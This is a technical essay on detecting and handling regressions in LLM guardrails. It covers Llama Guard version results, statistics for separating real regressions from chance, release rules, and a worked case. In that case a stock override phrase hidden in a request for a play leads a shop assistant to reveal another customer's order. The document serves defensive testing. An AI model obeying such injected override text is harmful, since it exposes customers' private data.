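Kang and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 risk categories from Instagram's policies. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, with large gains in categories such as misinformation. But F1 for hate speech, a common category, fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. They conclude that newer versions cover more risks but don't always do better on common ones.

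The hate-speech example is weak evidence of lost protection. The drop is small, and F1 can fall because a guard model flags more safe text, even if it catches just as much unsafe text. Their results in other domains contain much larger losses:

| Domain | F1, version 2 | F1, version 3 (8B) | F1, version 4 | Unsafe examples caught, version 2 | Unsafe examples caught, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
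| Online communities | 60.9 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 86.2% | 75.9% |
| Code generation | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 | 36.0% | 29.0% |
| GDPR (EU privacy law) | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| EU AI Act | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 | 53.4% | 3.8% |

Between versions 2 and 4, F1 rose in all three social-media groups and fell in the other nine groups tested. The Instagram comparison therefore makes the upgrade look better than it was overall. On the GDPR examples, the share caught fell from 60.2% to 3.4%, so at least 56.8% of them were blocked by version 2 but not by version 4.

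The EU AI Act loss matters less than it seems, because version 2 wasn't really distinguishing safe examples from unsafe ones. The dataset has about as many safe examples as unsafe ones, so version 2's figures imply that it flagged roughly 70% of the safe examples, a higher rate than for the unsafe ones. By the same calculation, it flagged only about a quarter of the safe GDPR examples, so the GDPR loss removed more useful protection.

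Kang and colleagues suggest that developers may let a model forget familiar risks while training it on new ones. Another possibility is that Meta's list of risks fits Instagram's rules better than European law. The study doesn't test either explanation. It also tested the guard models alone, so the lost blocks it found aren't necessarily regressions. By the veto argument, an operator can avoid these losses by running both versions and letting either one block.

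### How chance imitates regressions

In the Llama-2 comparison, 11 of the weaker prompts succeeded only with the perturbation layer and 9 only without it. Two equally good configurations can easily produce a split like this, even though each of the 11 looks like a regression.

Suppose an old and a new configuration both have a 90% chance of stopping each of 200 attacks. For any attack, the chance that the old configuration stops it and the new one doesn't is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. One run of each will therefore show 18 false regressions on average, usually between 10 and 26, and about 18 false gains.

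A tester can't predict the number of false regressions from the overall rate. If the configurations always stopped the same 180 attacks and never stopped the other 20, the rate would still be 90%, but there would be no false regressions. That number depends on how often the outcome of each attack varies, which the tester can learn only by repeating runs.

Requiring the old configuration to stop an attack in all of *r* runs and the new one in none, as in the earlier 200-attack example, removes false regressions quickly. If both really stop it with probability *s*, and the runs are independent, the chance of meeting this rule is

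*s*ʳ × (1 − *s*)ʳ = [*s*(1 − *s*)]ʳ

Multiplying by 200 gives the expected number of false regressions:

| Runs of each configuration | If both stop each attack 90% of the time | If both stop each attack 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The right-hand column is the worst case, because *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when *s* is 0.5. Three runs on each side are enough if both configurations stop the attacks 90% of the time, and six are enough whatever the rate. The first run counts as one of the six, so the tester needs at most five more on each side, and only for attacks that looked like regressions in that run.

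Rerunning a comparison removes only random variation. If the two sides ran with different settings or graders, as may have happened with DeepSeek in the audit, every rerun will reproduce the false regression.

The strict rule also misses partial losses. If the old configuration stops an attack 90% of the time and the new one 50%, the chance that five reruns on each side meet the rule is 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 2%. To detect a partial loss, the tester has to compare the two rates for that attack. For an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, the number of runs needed on each side is roughly

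7.84 × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] ÷ (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the chances that the old and new configurations stop the attack, and 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates. A fall from 90% to 50% needs about 17 runs on each side, and a fall from 90% to 80% needs about 196. Checking 18 suspected attacks with a Bonferroni correction nearly doubles both numbers.

Small losses are much easier to detect when they affect many attacks. If the new configuration stops each of the 200 attacks 80% of the time, down from 90%, running each attack once under each configuration will show about 200 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 36 apparent regressions and 200 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 16 apparent gains. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.008 for that split. The tester can be fairly confident that protection has fallen overall, even without enough runs to confirm a regression for any particular attack.

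## Whether a regression is a defect, and how to handle one

Once repeated runs have confirmed a regression, the operator can weigh it against the new configuration's gains like any other weakness, or treat it as a defect. A named person is then responsible for the defect, and it stays open until someone repairs it or formally accepts it. Calling a regression a defect doesn't automatically stop a release, but it keeps the loss from being overlooked when the average improves.

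### Where the idea comes from

In programming, a regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. A regression test repeats an old check after every change, often because that part of the program once had a bug. The program could do the job before the change, so a failure counts against the change even if the new version is better in other ways.

Web application firewalls, which filter requests to websites, are the older technology most similar to guardrails. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of attack-detection rules for these firewalls, and its *CRS Documentation* gives its aim as catching attacks in general with as few false alarms as possible. Its *Contribution Guidelines* call for two kinds of test with each rule. A positive test sends an attack and passes if the firewall's log contains the rule's number, while a negative test sends a legitimate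 request and passes if the number is absent. Ideally, a positive test triggers only the rule being tested, so that a failure points to one rule. The guidelines also warn that rewriting a pattern to make it faster often changes its meaning by accident, which is the kind of mistake these tests catch.

A test of this kind shows only that one rule still matches. A guardrail also needs a test of whether the whole firewall still stops the attack, because a new semantic layer can overrule a pattern filter. The filter then still flags the attack and passes its own test, but the attack succeeds.

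A similar concept for machine-learning models is the negative flip, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines as an item that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested items that are negative flips. The researchers trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one version with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without changing the average accuracy.

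Reducing the error rate doesn't eliminate regressions. When Yan and colleagues replaced a much older network with a far more accurate one, the classifications of 3% of the images still flipped from right to wrong. Copying the old model would have prevented these flips, but also any improvement. They had more success training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the items the old one got right. In a test with two versions of one network, this cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

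Later work found the same losses in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of open models and found that, on one set of programming tasks, each of five updates broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks the old version had solved. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to security and counts "robustness negative flips", where an update loses resistance to attack, which are the nearest equivalent to guardrail regressions.

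Published regression rates use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right. In the example with 200 attacks, six regressions give a rate of 3% by the first definition and 4.3% by the second. A tester can lower the first figure by adding attacks that neither configuration stops, so the second is the better basis for a limit.

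### The case, premise by premise

One reason to treat a regression as a defect is that the earlier configuration stopped the attack. The operator therefore has a working example and can measure how many harmless requests that configuration refused, whereas nobody may know whether an attack that has always succeeded can be stopped with acceptable side effects. The earlier result doesn't prove that the new configuration can stop the attack and keep all its other advantages, but it is a good reason to look for a way to do both.

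The second premise is that people may rely on the old protection. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that users form expectations of what a model can do and have to revise them when an update breaks something that used to work. Their experiments covered tasks such as summarization and arithmetic, so applying the argument to security is an analogy, but mistaken expectations probably do more harm there. Suppose a shop tests its assistant, finds that it resists requests for other customers' orders, and then connects it to the order database. If an update removes that resistance, the connection becomes dangerous even though nobody at the shop has changed it.

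The remaining premises are that an attacker needs only one opening and that an average gain doesn't close it. In the 200-attack example, the new configuration stops 25 more attacks than the old one, but that doesn't help a customer if an attacker obtains their data with one of the six attacks that now succeed.

These last two premises show that an average can't guarantee safety against a particular attack, but not that a regression is worse than an equally harmful attack that always succeeded. The old configuration let 60 of the 200 attacks through and the new one lets 35 through, so an attacker has an opening either way. A regression differs from other weaknesses in that a repair is known to exist and somebody may depend on the lost protection. If neither is true, for instance because the old filter was a prototype that nobody used, the operator can reasonably rank the regression alongside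 all other weaknesses by harm alone.

### What can be said against it

If the operator can run only the old configuration or the new one, 31 newly blocked attacks may well outweigh six newly missed ones of similar severity, and delaying the release would leave those 31 open. But the operator rarely has only these two options. When the change adds a layer, the operator can often keep both sets of blocks by blocking anything that either layer flags. The net gain is therefore a reason to release the new configuration soon while continuing to work on the six regressions.

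Some old blocks were accidental. The response filter described earlier blocked answers for not looking like refusals, so it stopped many attacks for a reason unrelated to their content. That fault should not be kept for the sake of those blocks, but the operator still needs to stop any attack that now succeeds, preferably by a sounder method.

The tester can measure how much protection an accidental block gave by running close variants of the attack against the old configuration. If it stopped the original attack but only one of 20 variants, an attacker could have got past it with a small change, and the loss is minor. If it stopped 18 of the 20, it was giving real protection, whatever the mechanism. Lost items were not necessarily all borderline cases. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers an update broke, although they studied answers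 to test questions, not filter verdicts.

**Restoring a block may bring back false refusals.** A veto that restores an old block often restores its mistakes too. This matters when choosing a repair, and a narrower repair may cause far fewer false refusals. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for retraining a guard model used by the security company Sangfor. When the model misses a new category of harm, the method keeps false refusals down by generating both harmful examples, such as requests for help with gambling, and harmless look-alikes, such as advice against it.

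Sangfor reports that its system closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios in two months without anyone taking over the work, and that each adaptation took 16 to 24 hours. These are the company's own results for threats it chose, and the scenarios were new gaps, not regressions. Still, the results suggest that an operator can often add protection without a large rise in false refusals.

**A zero-regression rule can lead developers to overfit the filter to its test corpus.** A developer who must make six tests pass can add six patterns that match exactly those texts. The tests then pass, but an attacker who changes one word gets through. Even without such shortcuts, a corpus that grows with every closed case slowly becomes a list of attacks the filter has been trained to catch. The remedy is to judge a repair on variants the developer hasn't seen, as with other held-out attacks. Teams should also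 remove outdated tests, such as an attack on a feature the product has dropped, because requiring them to pass can block useful changes.

### Strict, weighted and net-rate rules

A release rule defines which losses block the release of a new configuration. Writing it before the test matters because a team that has already seen a large average gain will find it easy to explain away six losses.

Under a strict rule, any confirmed regression holds the release. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues applied a similar rule to model updates, treating an update as an optimisation problem in which the negative flip rate had to be zero or stay below a fixed limit.

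Whether zero regressions is realistic depends on the kind of change. By the veto argument, adding a layer that can only block should cause no regressions if nothing else changes, so a strict rule has little downside there. Yan and colleagues' result suggests that replacing one classifier with another will almost certainly cause some regressions, even if the two are equally good. A strict rule would then prevent nearly every replacement, including those that greatly improve protection, unless the operator also keeps the old classifier running.

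A severity-weighted rule scores each regression by the harm it could do. Suppose a minor regression counts 1, a serious one 5 and a critical one 25. If four of the six regressions are minor and two are serious, they add up to 14. If the 31 gains are all minor, they add up to 31, and the new configuration passes. If one of the serious regressions were critical instead, the regressions would add up to 34 and the configuration would fail.

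This matches how most people think about harm, but adding up scores lets enough minor gains offset a critical loss. With 35 minor gains instead of 31, the configuration would pass again. An operator can prevent this by holding the release for any critical regression, regardless of the total. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and two careful people may choose different ones.

A limit on the net rate caps how much the attack success rate may rise, regardless of which individual attacks succeed. Conley and Chang propose one for language models. A tester would track the three attack procedures and the three types of content with the highest attack success rates. If any of the six rates rose by more than three percentage points between releases, the company could hold the model for review. In their tests, the procedures with the highest rates were impersonation, soft paraphrase and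 attacks that use system prompts, and the types of content with the highest rates were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

They chose three points because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model in their single-turn results, which was 2.11 points. But that margin is for one model's rate over all 2,006 prompts. The margin for the difference between two separately tested releases is √2 times as large, or 2.98 points, which is barely under three. Margins are also much larger within a single procedure. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 37.5%, the average for their worst procedure, the margin for one release is about 9.5 points, while a three-point rise is only three more successful prompts. Matching outcomes prompt by prompt would reduce this uncertainty, and some false alarms may be tolerable because the consequence is a review instead of a ban.

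Tracking only the three attack types with the highest success rates is a bigger problem for finding regressions, because the system already stops those types least often. A regression is an attack that used to fail, so the well-defended types have the most protection to lose. If the success rate of a type outside the top three rose from 2% to 30%, a rule that still tracked only the old top three would miss it. Guardrail operators should therefore apply the limit to every attack type and adjust for the number of comparisons.

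A net limit can also miss regressions that are offset by an equal number of gains, but it catches small losses spread across many attacks. Most operators would do well to combine the rules: a strict one for added veto layers and critical harm, a weighted one for replaced layers, and a net limit per family as an additional check. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend a similar approach for hosted language models, with separate tests for each category of risk and a "compatibility gate" that blocks any update that fails them. Their exploratory trials support the claim that such targeted tests find losses that overall scores miss.

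An operator can test the rule itself by planting a regression. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with a system that handles support tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt cut the share of tickets that complied with policy by 97 percentage points in one dataset and 93 in the other, and the system failed the release check both times. A subtler planted fault also led to a failed check, but in one dataset it lowered compliance by only 2 points, or about one ticket out of 60 in each dataset. A check this sensitive will probably stop some harmless releases too, so the operator should also run it on two copies of the same configuration.

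### One regression from discovery to closure

Suppose one of the six regressions is an attack on a shop's assistant. The message contains a stock phrase telling the model to drop its instructions, inside a request for a short play. The attack succeeds if the assistant reveals another customer's order. The surface layer used to block the message, but with the semantic layer added, the assistant reveals the order.

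The tester reruns the attack on both configurations. The old one stops it every time and the new one never does, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The tester also reads the responses to check that the grader didn't mistake an invented order for a real one.

A regression's severity rating should cover what an attacker gains, how much skill the attack takes, who would suffer, and whether anything outside the guardrail limits the damage. The tester rates this attack serious because it exposes personal data and uses a phrase that anyone can find online, although each success reveals only one order. To check whether the regression extends to similar attacks, the tester writes 20 variants with other scenes and wording. The old configuration stops 18 and the new one stops 5, so the regression affects a whole group of attacks.

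If the new configuration is already in use, the operator has to limit the damage. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a system that runs several guardrail versions side by side, so operators can immediately return customers to an older one. Going back here would let through the 31 attacks that only the new configuration stops. The framework also lets operators release signatures quickly, and a temporary signature for this attack may be the better choice while the operator works on a permanent fix.

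To find the responsible layer, the tester switches off one layer at a time and reruns the attack. The guardrail blocks the attack with the semantic layer off, but lets it through with the surface layer off or with both layers on. The log from the run with both on shows that the surface layer still flags the attack, so that layer works as before. The fault is in the combining rule, which follows the semantic layer whenever the two disagree.

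Switching layers off one at a time can fail to identify the cause of a regression if there are two separate causes. Suppose the update had also added a privacy layer that hid the stock phrase from the surface layer. With only the semantic layer off, the privacy layer would still hide the phrase, and with only the privacy layer off, the semantic layer would still overrule the block. The attack would succeed both times, so neither layer would look responsible. The tester can solve this by starting from the old configuration and adding each change alone, which would reproduce the regression in both cases. If an update contains many changes and only one causes the regression, it is quicker to test half of the remaining changes at a time, which finds one harmful change among 16 in four tests.

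**Repair the rule.** The simplest repair is to make any block final. A narrower one is to make only strong patterns final, such as the stock phrase, and to let the semantic layer overrule weak ones. The tester runs both candidates on the full corpus of 200 attacks and on 400 harmless look-alikes. Suppose the semantic layer's overruling caused all six regressions, and the results are:

| Configuration | Attacks stopped | Regressions from the old configuration | Harmless requests refused |
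|---|---|---|---|
| Old, surface layer only | 140 | – | 28 |
| New, semantic layer decides | 165 | 6 | 12 |
| New, any block final | 171 | 0 | 32 |
| New, strong patterns final | 170 | 1 | 15 |

Making any block final stops the most attacks but refuses more harmless requests than the old configuration did. The narrower repair stops one fewer attack and refuses 17 fewer harmless requests. A strict rule would require the first repair, but the operator here chooses the second, which leaves one minor regression to handle separately.

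Other causes need different repairs. If the operator had loosened a threshold, the tester would try tightening it again. If the semantic layer's own instructions had led it to release the attack wrongly, those instructions might need rewriting. In *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Uber describe a guardrail that works from written lists of allowed and forbidden requests. They look for overlaps between the lists and settle each one under a single rule, because contradictory entries make the classifier less certain.

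**The tester reruns every test after a repair**, because the repair creates another configuration, which may have regressions of its own. This is especially important after retraining a classifier, since any of its verdicts may change. The tester compares the repaired configuration with the old one and with the new one before the repair, to check that the 31 gains remain. In the table they do, because the repaired configuration stops 170 attacks, made up of the 165 that the new configuration already stopped and five of the six it had lost.

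The tester also uses the 20 variants, having shown the developer ten and kept ten back. The repaired configuration stops all ten that the developer saw and nine of the ten withheld. If it had stopped only two of the withheld variants, the likely explanation would be that the developer had matched the wording of the examples instead of removing the cause.

The operator can first run the repaired configuration in "shadow mode" to see how often it would refuse real customers. Pal and colleagues use the term for a guardrail that examines real traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them.

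The tester adds the attack, the variants and a few harmless requests for short plays to the next version of the corpus. The tester also adds a check on the surface layer alone and one on the final outcome, following the firewall project's practice. The record includes the cause, so that a future developer who finds the combining rule too strict can see why it is there.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed suite of important cases and earlier failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt template, or the method for ranking retrieved documents changes, or the documents themselves get a major update. The tests check for broken limits, such as weakened refusals, rather than identical text. A hosted model also needs scheduled tests because, as Chishti and colleagues point out, its provider can change it without announcing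 a new version.

The person responsible can close the case when the repaired configuration blocks the original attack every time it is repeated, does at least as well as the old configuration on variants the developer never saw, causes no regression that hasn't been accepted, and refuses no more harmless requests than the limit allows.

### Accepting a known loss

The one remaining regression matched only a weak pattern, and it reveals part of the assistant's system prompt, which contains nothing secret. Making any block final would stop it but add 17 refusals among the 400 look-alikes. An operator may reasonably accept this regression. Because that is a decision about risk, it should be made by the person who answers for the harm, such as the head of the service, and not by the developer who wants to release the new layer. If a regression could expose customers' data, that person should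 also consult whoever is responsible for privacy.

An operator has more freedom to accept a risk to itself than a risk to other people. If a shop's system prompt leaks, the shop bears the consequences. But if a regression lets an applicant use hidden text to raise their score in a recruiter's system, it harms the other applicants, who have no say in the decision. Operators shouldn't accept critical losses, such as help with serious violence, in exchange for convenience or fewer false refusals.

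The firewall project makes part of this choice in advance by sorting its rules into four "paranoia levels". At the default level, rule writers should avoid false alarms even though some attacks may get through, while at the highest level they should miss no attacks and accept more false alarms. An operator who moves from the highest level to the default therefore knows that some requests will no longer be blocked. A guardrail operator can similarly write down which kinds of blocks a looser setting may remove.

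A decision to accept a regression needs an end date, or it becomes permanent because nobody reviews it. The acceptance might last for 90 days or until the next version of the semantic layer, whichever comes first. The record should name the person who accepted the regression, the reason, the expected harm and anything that reduces it, such as an alert when a response contains text from the system prompt. The team should reopen the case early if the attack appears in real traffic, somebody publishes it, or the system prompt comes to include something confidential. Customers who were told that the guardrail stops this kind of attack should be told that it no longer does.

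The test stays in the corpus, marked as a known failure. It no longer holds up releases, but the tester still records its result on each run. If a later configuration stops the attack again, the operator can remove the mark, after which a new failure counts as a regression.

### Tests whose result varies

Programmers call a test flaky if its result varies when nothing has changed. Many teams rerun a flaky test until it passes, which is dangerous when the test is of a guardrail. An attack that succeeds in one run out of three still matters, because an attacker can also try three times.

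Single runs can also miss real losses. An item that doesn't flip may still have become much less reliable, as *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out. If the old configuration stopped an attack 99% of the time and the new one stops it 60% of the time, a single comparison will usually show no change.

When a test's result varies between runs, the record should give the percentage of runs in which the attack was stopped and the number of runs, instead of "stopped" or "not stopped". Suppose long experience shows that the old configuration stops an attack 90% of the time. The tester could run the attack 20 times on each new configuration and raise an alarm if it is stopped in 14 or fewer runs. If the true rate is still 90%, a false alarm occurs about 1% of the time. The alarm goes off 98% of the time if the true rate has fallen to 50%, but only about 20% of the time if it has fallen to 80%.

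With 50 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 43%. After an alarm, the operator should therefore run a fresh batch, judge it separately from the first, and hold the release only if the test fails again. The test counts as undecided until those runs finish. If the attack could cause critical harm, the operator should wait for the result before releasing the configuration.

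The importance of a drop in block rate also depends on how many times an attacker can try. With ten independent attempts, a fall from 99% to 90% raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 65%. A fall from 50% to 40% hardly matters, because at least one of the ten attempts would almost always have succeeded before the drop. An operator with limited time should first investigate attacks that used to fail nearly always and now sometimes succeed.
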